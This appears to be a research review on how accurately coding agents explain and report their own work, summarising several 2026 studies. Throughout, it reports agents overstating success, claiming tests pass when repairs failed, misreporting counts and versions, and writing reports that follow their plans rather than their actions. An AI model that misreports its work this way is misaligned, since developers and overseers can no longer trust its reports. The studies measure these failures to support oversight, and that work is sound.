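If the owner only wants to know whether an order of exactly 100 gets a discount, they can run a test, and the agent's reason is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues provide evidence on how far this holds in real coding work. They collected 400 attempts by four open-weight models at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of realistic programming tasks, and checked the factual claims in the models' reasoning about the existing code, the requirements and the proposed fix. The reasons a model gives for its decisions usually depend on such claims.

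At least 9.6% of the claims were false, but most of the false ones did no damage. They appeared in 205 of the 212 successful attempts. For example, one agent made the false claim that every workaround of a certain kind in a web browser used an automatically generated name. The workaround it added did use one, so its code was right.

Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 failed attempts to at least one false claim, and found 182 such claims in total. For each claim, they replayed the attempt up to the moment before submission and told the agent the truth about that claim. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of the 182 replays. This shows that a stated belief gives a reviewer something useful to correct. The replays do not quite confirm that the false claims caused the defects, as Wang and colleagues conclude, because the correction also told the agent where to look.

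In 129 of those 162 replays, fixing the defect made no difference to the test results, sometimes because other defects remained and sometimes because no test covered the behaviour. In one task, an agent working on forum software had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. Its reasoning about whether capital letters mattered ended with "Probably exact." The forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". The tests missed this, but anyone reading the agent's reasoning would have seen a guess that needed checking. Tests make stated reasons unnecessary only for the behaviour they cover, and a doubtful reason can suggest where to add a test.

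Reading a model's stated reasons won't reveal every defect. Wang and colleagues found no false claim directly linked to a defect in the other 61 failures. One agent correctly listed a function among those it had to move to a new file, then deleted it from the old file but never added it to the new one.

A false reason can also do harm later, even if the code works now. Suppose the note "I followed the existing convention" stays in the shop's project history, though the convention had nothing to do with the first edit. The owner later notices the discount on orders of exactly 100 and asks another agent to correct it. That agent reads the note, concludes that the two rules belong together, and changes free shipping to `>` as well. Customers whose orders exactly meet the free-shipping threshold then lose the free shipping that the owner meant them to have.

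The risk is greatest when the note is the only record of a design choice. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) draws on a list of 15 kinds of information that developers want about why code changed, including the need for the change, its goal, the alternatives considered and the evidence that the solution works. A reader can check a stated goal against the original request, and the evidence against the log. But if an agent says it considered and rejected a design that it never ran a command to try, the reader may have nothing to check that statement against. Records written by people often lack reasons too. Only 15.2% of the developers' messages in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* explained why a change was necessary.

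One response is to keep more of the history automatically. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a system that stores each repair to each piece of code in a database, so a developer can trace a suspicious line back through earlier versions. This history can show what the agent tried and in what order, but not why the model produced a particular line.

For a design choice, the owner may not need to know why the agent wrote `>=`. It is more useful to decide whether the discount and free shipping *should* follow the same rule, which the owner can do without knowing the agent's reason. If the owner replaces the agent's note with "Discount applies only above 100; free shipping is a separate rule", the next person to edit the file will have a reason that the owner actually holds.

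## Whether explanations describe what the code does

After deciding what the discount rule should be, the owner still needs to know whether the code follows it. The agent's description of the code is the quickest guide, and anyone can test it by running the program, which they can't do with a stated reason. In an early study of Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, researchers judged 67.2% of its explanations correct. Recent studies use different kinds of explanation and different grading methods, so no single figure has replaced that one.

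Explanations are also hard to score for accuracy. One common method counts the words a model's text shares with a human-written reference. But "discount for orders over 100" and "discount for orders of 100 or over" share nearly all their words and give different results for an order of exactly 100. *Beyond Lexical Similarity* argues that such scores don't measure whether documentation is good enough to write correct code from, and proposes testing that directly.

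### Setting an exam on the explanation

In *ExplainBench*, Pan, Kang and colleagues (2026) also judge an explanation by what a reader can do with it. A coding agent tries to fix a bug and explains its patch (the changes it made). Another language model then takes a multiple-choice exam about the bug and the patch, using only the explanation. The explanation is rated higher the more questions that model answers correctly.

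The Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), in *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), describes the exam in detail. Its questions ask either what the program should do or what the agent's patch actually does, and they ask this about either the whole program or a single location in the code. If the shop owner had reported that orders of exactly 100 were wrongly getting the discount, and an agent had tried to fix it, the questions might look like this:

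| | Intended behaviour | Actual effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole program** | A test reads "for every order, the discount applies exactly when ___". What fills the gap? | What happens when this test runs before the patch, and what happens after it? |
| **Single location** | On this line, for an order of 100, what value should `discount` have? | What value does `discount` have after the patch, or did the patch change nothing? |

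The right answers come from running code, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds correct. The whole-program questions use property-based tests, which check a rule that should hold for every valid input. Pan and colleagues ran each test to confirm that it failed on the buggy program and passed on the version the project's developers had fixed. For questions about intended behaviour, they hid the part of the test that contains the rule. For questions about the patch, they showed the whole test and asked for the test's result, which might be a pass or a specific error on a specific line.

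For questions about a single location, the researchers recorded the values of variables at each step of two runs of the program, one with the bug and one with the developers' fix. The point where the two recordings diverge shows where the program went wrong and what the value there should have been. Running the program with the agent's patch shows what the value became. The researchers reviewed these differences by hand.

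An agent that understands the bug but fails to fix it may describe the intended behaviour correctly and the actual behaviour wrongly, and so do well on only one half of this test. If it admitted that "orders of exactly 100 still get the discount", it could get full marks for describing the patch's effect, even though the patch was useless.

GPT-5-mini took the exam. Pan and colleagues chose a fairly weak model because a stronger one might work out the answers from its own knowledge and make a poor explanation look good. To check the model's answers, two researchers independently answered 40 of the questions, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.7 between the people and the model. If chance alone accounted for 10 matching answers out of 40, that would mean 31 matching answers.

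The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bugs that developers often use to compare coding agents. Pan and colleagues could use 297 of them. In 67 of the other cases, recording the program changed its behavior, and one test produced a recording of 70 gigabytes. The researchers found no sign that these exclusions had skewed the overall results.

The exam is harsher than ordinary code review in one respect, because a maintainer can read the changed lines as well as the explanation. It more closely resembles the situation of a developer who reads only the agent's message.

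### Agents that fix bugs well and explain them less well

Pan and colleagues tested five coding agents and found that they ranked differently on explanations than on repairs. According to Sina, trae-agent fixed the most bugs, 82%, but came fourth for explanations with a score of 0.558 out of 1. OpenHands fixed 73% and came first for explanations with 0.597. The top four explanation scores were close, all within 0.04 of each other. Only mini-SWE-agent was far behind, at 0.435, and it also fixed the fewest bugs, 59%.

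Some of the difference may come from what the agents' designers asked for. ITBear's *AI代码助手“说一套做一套”？* (2026), another press account, says OpenHands must submit a structured explanation when it finishes a job, while trae-agent's tool for finishing a job has no field for one. The instructions for mini-SWE-agent never mention explanations. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the underlying model couldn't have explained its patch. Pan and colleagues also built an audit agent that runs extra tests and revises explanations, and it improved those of all five agents.

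Scores differed much more between whole-program and single-location questions than between agents. OpenHands scored 0.723 on the intended behaviour of the whole program but only 0.353 on the intended behaviour at a single location, and the other agents showed a similar pattern. The lower score is the one that matters to the shop owner, whose problem is one comparison on one line. An agent could correctly explain that the discount should reward large orders without telling the owner whether an order of exactly 100 qualifies.

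Explanations could score low on single locations because they left out details, rather than because they were mostly false. Few people would expect a short summary to give the value of a variable partway through a calculation. ExplainBench distinguishes missing details from false claims by including an option in every question for "the explanation doesn't contain enough information". The explanation was too vague if the reader chooses that option, and it probably misled the reader if the reader confidently chooses a wrong answer.

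When trae-agent explained what the whole program should do, the main fault was vagueness. The explanation lacked the necessary information for 32% of these questions and led to a wrong answer for only about 5%. Vagueness takes up the owner's time, but they can notice it. Someone who reads "fixed the discount threshold" can tell that they still don't know what happens at 100, and can ask.

Pan and colleagues found that agents often described a patch as correct when it was not. In the clearest example in Sina's account, an agent called Lingxi announced that it had completely resolved a bug with a robust solution and that 59 related tests passed. But the method it had changed never ran during the test that reproduced the bug, so the patch could not have affected the result. No test covered the function that had caused the bug. The 59 passes may well have been real, and Lingxi may have described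 its new lines accurately, but the patch did not fix the reported bug.

ITBear reports that agents claimed the tests would pass in 79.3% of the cases where the repair had failed, though the same article later gives the figure as 73%. At either rate, an agent's claim to have fixed a bug would be weak evidence that it had. Suppose trae-agent fixes 82 of 100 bugs and always announces its successes. At the higher rate, it also announces success for about 14 of the 18 failures, so about 85% of its 96 announcements are true. Without the announcement, the owner would already have been 82% confident that a bug was fixed, so the announcement adds only three percentage points. For mini-SWE-agent, which ITBear says made the false claim in 83% of failures, confidence would rise from 59% to about 63%.

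An agent that fixes nearly everything will therefore seem to explain its work accurately even if it always reports success. Its explanations are useful mainly when a repair fails, which is when these agents' explanations were least accurate.

### Explaining why a program failed

Before fixing a bug, an agent has to work out what caused it. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) studies explanations of what caused a failure. A faulty line causes a visible failure only if the program runs it, it produces a wrong value, and that value reaches the output. The shop's `>=` runs on every order but produces a wrong value only when the total is exactly 100. A good failure explanation has to include that condition, because "the discount code is faulty" would fit many other bugs.

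The researchers tested which information helps a model write such explanations. They used eight kinds, including the code, the failing test, the error message, the function's written description and several extracts containing only the lines connected with the failure. They tried each kind alone, every pair, every group of three and all eight together, which makes 93 combinations. Three inexpensive models each explained 12 bugs three times per combination, for a planned total of more than 10,000 explanations.

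Code and tests improved the explanations most. Larger collections of material, especially those with a lot of prose, tended to make the explanations vaguer. This may be relevant to coding agents, which typically write their reports after long sessions full of search results and abandoned attempts, but Porbeck and colleagues tested only single requests.

They scored each explanation on six yes-or-no criteria:

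- The text is readable, at or below a school grade level of 12.
- It identifies the right problem.
- It gives a coherent chain of causes.
- It suggests concrete next steps.
- It refers to the code at least twice, by line number or by function name.
- It is brief.

A wrong explanation can easily meet some of these criteria. For example, an agent that blames the wrong two functions still passes the test for referring to the code. A language model judged the more demanding criteria, such as whether the explanation identified the right problem, and in each run the same model also wrote the explanation and attempted the repair. A model that misunderstood a bug might therefore approve its own wrong explanation. The researchers were aware that model judges can be biased and compared the scores with human ratings in a user study.

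They also used a test that is harder to game, asking the model to repair the bug with and without the explanation. Repairs succeeded more often with the explanations in the highest-scoring quarter. With the lowest-scoring explanations, some repairs went worse than with none. The first result is partly to be expected, because an easy bug is easier both to explain and to fix. The second is more useful to someone deciding whether to read an agent's account, since it suggests that a poor explanation can be worse than none. However, the test measured how models act on explanations, and a person might be more or less sceptical.

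A side result of this study affects how to interpret all the others. Porbeck and colleagues took their bugs from Defects4J, a well-known collection of Java bugs that may have been in the models' training data, and translated them into Python by hand to make them harder to recognise. Without an explanation, the models fixed 72% to 78% of the original Java bugs but only 31% to 50% of the translated ones. The comparison isn't exact, because people inspected the Java repairs and a test checked the Python ones. But it is consistent with the suspicion that models do better on well-known bugs partly because they have memorised them, and a model that has memorised a bug can presumably explain it well too.

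### Explaining security flaws

The best recent result comes from computer security. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) gave four models functions from real software and asked them whether each function contained a vulnerability, where it was, what type it was and why the code was unsafe. The researchers marked the four models' explanations for 251 functions by hand, 1,004 in all. An explanation earned full marks for correctness only if it gave the right vulnerability type, location and underlying cause. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, did this for 235 of the 251 functions (93.6%).

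The other models varied more. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini scored zero about five times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A zero meant the answer named the wrong type or was fundamentally incorrect.

Every function in the study was vulnerable. A program that printed "vulnerable" each time would have scored 100% for detection, so the detection figures are weak evidence of judgment. The explanations are better evidence, because such a program could not name the right flaw on the right line. But without safe functions, the study cannot show how often Haiku would write an equally convincing explanation of a flaw that isn't there. That rate matters to a developer using Haiku to check new code, since most functions are presumably safe.

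The vulnerabilities also came from a public database with published descriptions and repairs. Given the drop Porbeck and colleagues saw after translating their bugs, some of Haiku's 93.6% may come from training data that described these flaws. New code from a coding agent has no published descriptions or repairs.

Lira and colleagues describe a flaw in libgit2, a library for working with project histories, that involved two functions in different files. When given an empty message, the first function reported success and returned a pointer to nothing. The second used that pointer without checking it. The first function might have been safe if the second had included a check, so its own code doesn't settle whether there is a vulnerability. An explanation can therefore describe every line of a function accurately and still be wrong about the danger.

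Showing the models the functions that the target function called often made detection worse. On the same 237 functions, GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 54.0%, while Haiku's fell only slightly, from 99.2% to 97.9%. The researchers graded explanations only in the version of the test without this extra code, so the study doesn't show whether Haiku's explanations would have been as good with it.

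### Why the figures are so far apart

Haiku's 93.6% and OpenHands's 0.353 are compatible because they come from different tasks. Haiku had one function to read, and the answer was a well-documented type of security flaw. ExplainBench required the exact value of an expression while a program was running. A model can recognize that a function has a buffer overflow and still be wrong about the value a variable holds on a given line.

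Models also have trouble explaining how the parts of a software project fit together. *RepoProbe and Edit Bias* (2026) reports that the best models scored 62.7% on a benchmark of open-ended questions about this. An agent explaining a change to the shop's pricing might describe the pricing function correctly but be wrong about which other parts of the shop call it. The agent in Yang and colleagues' search-limit case made this kind of mistake.

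The RepoProbe article also describes edit bias, a model's tendency to propose changes to code when asked to explain it. In its example, a developer asks how data flows through a module and gets back a list of edits. In a tool that can apply edits directly, this tendency could also make explanations misleading. If the shop owner asks "how does the discount work?" and the agent changes `>=` to `>` before answering, its accurate explanation of the new code will be wrong about the code that has been charging customers.

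Authorship may also matter. The vulnerability and failure studies asked models about existing code, while ExplainBench asked agents about patches they had just written. An agent usually stops working because it has concluded that its patch is good, and it may then repeat that conclusion in its explanation. That would account for the false announcements of success. But these studies differ in too many other ways to show how much authorship contributes. A direct test would have one model explain its own failed patches and an equal number from other models, with the same exam for both.

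These results support trusting an explanation more or less depending on what it covers. A statement of what a change is for is usually right or visibly incomplete. Explanations convey least about exact behaviour at a boundary, such as an order of exactly 100, which is also easy to test. A claim that a repair works is worth little until somebody has run the case that originally failed.

### When the model chose the names

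A model reading code also reads the names in it. Programmers choose names to tell other people what the code is for, and the computer ignores their meaning. The agent could have put the shop's rule in a function of its own:

    def is_over_100(total):
        return total >= 100

A function with "over" in its name might check whether a total is at least 100. A model that describes this function as "checks whether the total is over 100" may have taken the description from the name without working through the comparison.

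*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) investigates this by making the names in a program progressively worse while keeping its structure and behaviour fixed. A fall in accuracy alone would not show that a model relies on the names, because unfamiliar-looking code might just confuse it, so the study checks whether the wrong answers lean in the direction the misleading names suggest. For a total of 100, the shop's function returns "true". A model that relied on the function's name would consistently answer "false", while a confused model might give varied answers.

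The researchers found that models were sensitive to naming, then tested whether attempts to reduce the effect would remove it. This sensitivity is often useful because most names in well-kept code are accurate and reading them saves effort. Relying on names is riskier when an agent has written both the name and the code, as with the comments generated from faulty code in the bug-fixing experiments mentioned earlier.

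The owner can test whether a description depends on the names or comments by changing them. In a copy of the file, they could rename `is_over_100` to `check_a`, delete the comments and ask a fresh session what the function returns for 99, 100 and 101. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses a related idea, rewriting the buggy code and asking the model to defend its original fix against the new version. If the answer for 100 is "true" with the neutral name and "false" with the original one, and the difference persists over several runs, the wording is the likely cause. Running a function this short on 100 is quicker, so renaming is more useful for code that is hard to run by itself, such as a function that needs a live payment system.

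## False claims in coding agents' reports

ExplainBench and the other tests of accuracy used bugs that researchers had chosen in advance. In ordinary work, an agent reports on whatever its user asked for, and nobody has prepared the right answers, but several studies from 2026 still measure how often these reports are wrong. Their rates range from 1.7% to 37%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

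### Unsupported claims in everyday reports

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers on public projects agreed to share. They took one report from each session where they could, for a total of 435. One researcher compared each report's claims with the conversation and log that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unsupported claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), counting a claim as unsupported if it was false or went beyond the records.

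This standard was demanding but reasonable. In one session, an agent ran a standard installation command and reported that it had generated a certain file. Nothing in the log confirmed that the file existed, but they accepted the claim because the command normally creates it. But some of the mismatches they found were fairly small. For example, one agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users actually had to press a "Load more" button.

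The unsupported claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. Of the 162 affected reports, 62 had one unsupported claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The researchers also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and its published scores imply that about 484 of those claims, or one in five, were unsupported. At least 336 of them must have come from the 57 reports with three or more, about six each. A reader who finds one unsupported claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

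Yang and colleagues describe the 37% as a finding about their sample, not an estimate for all coding agents. The developers were early adopters who chose to share their sessions, and sessions may have left no record if the developers abandoned the work. The true share within the sample could also be higher, because the researchers could not tell from the records whether some claims were true and did not count those against the agent.

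### How reports go wrong

Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of false claim agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. This set can't show how common those kinds are in reports generally. For example, users are probably more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a mistaken account of why it failed.

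| Kind of false claim | What goes wrong | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | The work covers less, or achieves less, than the agent reported | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observation | The agent gives a wrong number, action or test result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanation | The agent states a cause it has not established, or a rule that is wrong | 42 | 12.4% |
| Misattributed evidence | The agent credits real work or results to the wrong file, version or source | 28 | 8.3% |

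The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one kind.

In one case of overstated success, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request that came from a contributor's fork (the contributor's own copy of the project). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to a new branch (a separate line of development) in the main project, while the pull request tracked a branch in the fork. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

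A misreported observation can be as simple as a wrong count. One agent added four files to a list of six pending tasks and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14, when it was 10. Another agent misattributed evidence when it uploaded a fix and said it was "already on that PR". The project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged version didn't contain it.

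In the case of a faulty explanation, a user asked why a tool called Fractor hadn't printed its usual closing message. The agent answered that Fractor doesn't print the message in a dry run, which is a trial that makes no changes. The user then shared the output of a dry run that included the message, which disproved the agent's claim but left the missing message unexplained.

### Real work behind false claims

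The 225 passing tests, the four new task files and the uploaded fix were all real. Anyone who checked the logs to see whether the agents had invented their work would have found plenty of evidence that they hadn't. But the agents also made claims about what the work had achieved or where it had ended up, and the logs did not support those claims.

In 56 of the 339 claims, the agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of more than it showed. One agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging when the user's program started. It tested the plugin with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it immediately, and it hung again.

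Another agent, working on a database, had to make sure new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests for this passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain kind of key. A third agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the previous version.

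Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state the conditions of a check and say what remains unverified. The plugin's author could have reported that the plugin started with a mock client and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. The user would still have had the good news and would also have known to try the plugin in the real program next.

### The cost of a false claim

Yang and colleagues also traced what happened in 286 cases after users challenged such claims. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than half an hour. These times leave out the gaps in which the user was reading, thinking or typing.

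The false report caused only part of this trouble. In the pull request case, the agent would have had to find the contributor's fork and upload the work again even if it had admitted the problem at once. The false report delayed that work and left the user to discover that it was necessary.

Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Without the first challenge in each case, the figure is still 30.71%. Some of this dissatisfaction was presumably with software that still didn't work, rather than with the agent's account of it.

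### Pull request descriptions that don't match the code

Agents also report on their work in pull request descriptions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,247 of these descriptions with the code changes they accompanied. The pull requests came from five agents and from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity.

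Nobody could read all of them closely, so the researchers used a formula that gives each description a score between 0 and 1:

    score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

*Scope* measures whether the description's length fits the amount of code changed. *File types* measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. *Task type* measures whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. A score below 0.61 counts as a clear mismatch.

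Suppose the shop's agent changed only the pricing file but wrote that it had also added tests and documentation. If the description scored 0.8 for scope, 0.2 for file types and 0.9 for task type, the total would be 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.59, a clear mismatch. But if the agent wrote only "Orders over 100 now get the discount", the description could get a perfect score even though the code uses `>=`, because nothing in the formula depends on the condition.

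By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly mismatched the code. To test the formula, two researchers read 600 pull requests and judged 42 of the descriptions misaligned. The formula flagged 23 of those 42 and wrongly flagged eight others. Since it missed nearly half of the mismatches in this sample, the 1.7% is probably too low.

The simplest correction for the misses and false alarms gives about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. However, the 600 pull requests included an unusually large share of low scores, so the formula may miss more in ordinary use. In the sample, 19 of the 569 descriptions that passed were misaligned. If the same share of all passing descriptions were misaligned, the total would be nearer 4.6%. By either estimate, descriptions that clearly fail to match the code are uncommon.

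*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their code changes. This supports the low rate, but similarity in meaning is a crude test of accuracy. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model instead of their formula, it flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-checked sample were correct.

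The researchers then classified 432 descriptions with partial or clear mismatches. In 45.4% of them, the main problem was what they call phantom changes, which were described but weren't in the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholder or generic text.

### How many were unfinished drafts?

Projects accepted only 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches. Projects accepted just eight of those. Among the other four agents' pull requests, projects accepted about 62% with a mismatch and 82% without. The overall gap therefore doesn't by itself show that maintainers noticed the false descriptions and rejected the work because of them.

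Many of Copilot's mismatches may come from its unusual way of working. According to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot coding agent*, the agent opens a pull request as soon as it receives a task, before it has written any code. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, explain that the pull request's description starts as a plan with a checklist, which Copilot updates as it works. If the session breaks down or the user loses interest, the plan can remain in the description without the code. Gong and colleagues' method would count this as a mismatch, although the agent may never have said that the work was finished.

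Several details fit this explanation. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of the partial and clear mismatches in Copilot's descriptions. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty code changes, the label "[WIP]" (work in progress) and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", all of which suggest an unfinished draft. Clearly mismatched pull requests also averaged 0.37 comments, compared with 0.64 for the rest, so they seem to have been neglected rather than disputed.

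None of these studies counted the drafts, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Sohail and colleagues found that 49 of 7,631 later Copilot pull requests included a session that stopped before Copilot did any work. At that rate, Gong and colleagues' 2,675 Copilot pull requests would include about 17 such failures, far fewer than 234. But sessions that stopped partway through or that users abandoned could account for many more.

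Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 306 rejected bug fixes by four agents. They attributed 23 rejections to the agent failing, a category that includes pull requests with no code, but found no clear reason for 151 others. One reviewer they quote complained that "this PR is not doing what it says", so at least some mismatches between description and code were not just plans the agent had abandoned.

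Other descriptions may have been accurate at first and then gone out of date. On 30 July 2025, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* that Copilot would now revise its descriptions as it responded to feedback. Gong and colleagues took their pull requests from a dataset that ends two days later, according to *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), so nearly all of the descriptions predate the change.

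We also can't tell much from the acceptance figures about whether maintainers noticed the mismatches. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read 109 rejected Copilot pull requests from the same dataset and found that 80.7% had no explanation for the rejection. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 600 rejected pull requests by five agents and found that 228 had closed without any meaningful human involvement.

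Gong and colleagues found that the lower acceptance rate persisted after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. They did not control for whether the work was finished, which may matter most. Their finding on speed is also fragile. The 115 mismatched pull requests that projects accepted took 55.8 hours to merge on average, against 16.0 hours for the others. But the breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 and implies an average of only about 34 hours, so a few very slow cases may account for much of the difference.

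### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded nearly half of these episodes, often because the model had flagged an agent for skipping work that might have been done outside the recorded conversation. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

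Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked an agent to check, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent said it had reviewed everything and all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature by adding an IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a given report is to be false. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, developers would have objected to a false report in at most 18% of sessions. Yang and colleagues found unsupported claims in twice that share of reports, which suggests that developers don't complain about many such claims. But the comparison is loose, because Tang and colleagues included many older sessions and a wider range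 of tools.

Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so false reports didn't necessarily become more common. Agents may have improved faster at other things, such as writing correct code.

Even the rise in the share of self-reporting problems is uncertain. Developers use some agents inside a code editor and others from the command line. When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, neither showed a statistically significant rise. Self-reporting problems made up a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.66%) than in editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions became more common in the later months, so the shift to the command line may explain much of the trend.

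Yang and colleagues found their 339 admitted claims by searching Tang and colleagues' examples of inaccurate self-reporting, so the two studies' accounts of how reports go wrong are not independent. The 37% figure is separate because it comes from sessions that Yang and colleagues sampled at random.

### Why 37% and 1.7% can both be right

| | Yang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
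|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | 37.24% of reports | 1.7% of pull requests | 22.58% of episodes of pushback |
| **What counts** | At least one unsupported claim | A description that clearly mismatches the code as a whole | A developer's objection to the agent's account of its work |
| **Method** | Researchers compared claims with the log | A formula compared descriptions with code changes | A language model read the conversations |
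| **Period** | January to April 2026 | January to July 2025 | September 2024 to April 2026 |

The 37% figure counts every report with at least one unsupported claim, so a report with six claims has six chances to be counted. Counting individual claims instead would lower the figure to about 20%.

The 1.7% also depends on what counts as a mismatch. Gong and colleagues treated partly accurate descriptions as matching the code, so the agent that announced "All tasks complete" after fixing most of a database would probably have passed their test.

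The methods also check different kinds of claims. A formula that uses only the description and the changed code can't detect false claims about whether tests ran, whether a service restarted or which version is live. Yang and colleagues could check such claims against the log, and many of the false claims they describe were of this kind.

The period probably matters less than the choice of agents. OpenAI's Codex wrote about 72% of the pull requests in Gong and colleagues' study, and Claude Code wrote fewer than 1%. In SWE-chat, Claude models produced almost 95% of the responses for which Tang and colleagues could identify the model. The two rates therefore describe mostly different systems, and comparing them can't reliably show whether agents' reports are getting better or worse.

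The rate of false claims can be much higher than any of these figures when it is calculated only over failed tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested agents on tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program could check the result. Agents that explicitly signalled when they were finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. At that rate, an agent that failed a fifth of its tasks would falsely claim success on about 15% of all its tasks.

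The three studies' methods could give different results for the agent's description of the shop's discount. Gong and colleagues' formula would not flag the description, since the agent did change the pricing rule. Tang and colleagues would count the problem only if the owner noticed it and complained in the conversation. Yang and colleagues would probably count it, because the `>=` in the log contradicts "over 100" in the report.

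## What reports leave out, and reviews that were never finished

An agent can mislead the shop owner without writing anything false. If it reports "I added the discount to the pricing file" but leaves out that the tests crashed before they started, the owner has no reason to ask about the tests. But no report can mention everything, so counting omissions doesn't by itself show whether the owner missed anything important.

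### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. They matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log and calculated:

    omission = 1 - (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log)

Suppose the shop's agent searches for the pricing code, reads the pricing file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the help page. It then reports, "I added the discount, and the tests pass." Its two claims match two of the five actions, so omission is 1 - 2/5 = 0.6.

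In the 5,115 sessions with enough data, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The true share may be lower, because a language model did some of the matching, and when the researchers checked its results by hand, they found it had counted too many actions as reported.

The median omission of 0.949 sounds worse than it is, because it mostly reflects how short the reports are. Each claim can match only one action, so a typical report of four claims on a log of 59 actions can't have an omission below 0.93, however good it is.

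The same is true of their second measure, for which a language model read only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log. Its lists scored 0.202 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. But the researchers told it not to add actions that an agent would plausibly have taken, even though a developer who reads "I edited the pricing file" can safely assume that the agent opened the file first. An error-free list of four actions from a log of 59 would also score only about 0.13.

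The omission rate in agents' reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. An owner therefore can't learn much about the quality of an edit from how little the agent wrote about it.

### Drift toward the plan

What an agent chooses to include may matter more than how much it leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared how well the report matched the plan and the log:

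    drift = (report steps that appear in the plan, in order / all report steps)
          - (report steps that appear in the log, in order / all report steps)

A positive result means the report is closer to the plan, and a negative one means it is closer to the log. Suppose the shop's agent plans five steps, takes five different ones, and writes a report with four:

| | Steps |
|---|---|
| **Plan** | Read the pricing file, edit it, run the tests, edit the help page, run the site builder |
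| **Log** | Read the pricing file, read the settings, edit the pricing file, read the help page, edit the help page |
| **Report** | Edited the pricing file, ran the tests, edited the help page, ran the site builder |

All four reported steps appear in the plan, but only the two edits appear in the log, so drift is 4/4 - 2/4 = 0.5. The owner now believes that the tests ran.

Reports didn't usually drift like this. Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero and 38.7% had a positive score. But drift tended to be higher in sessions where agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of .548. The median was negative in sessions that followed the plan exactly and positive in those that largely abandoned it.

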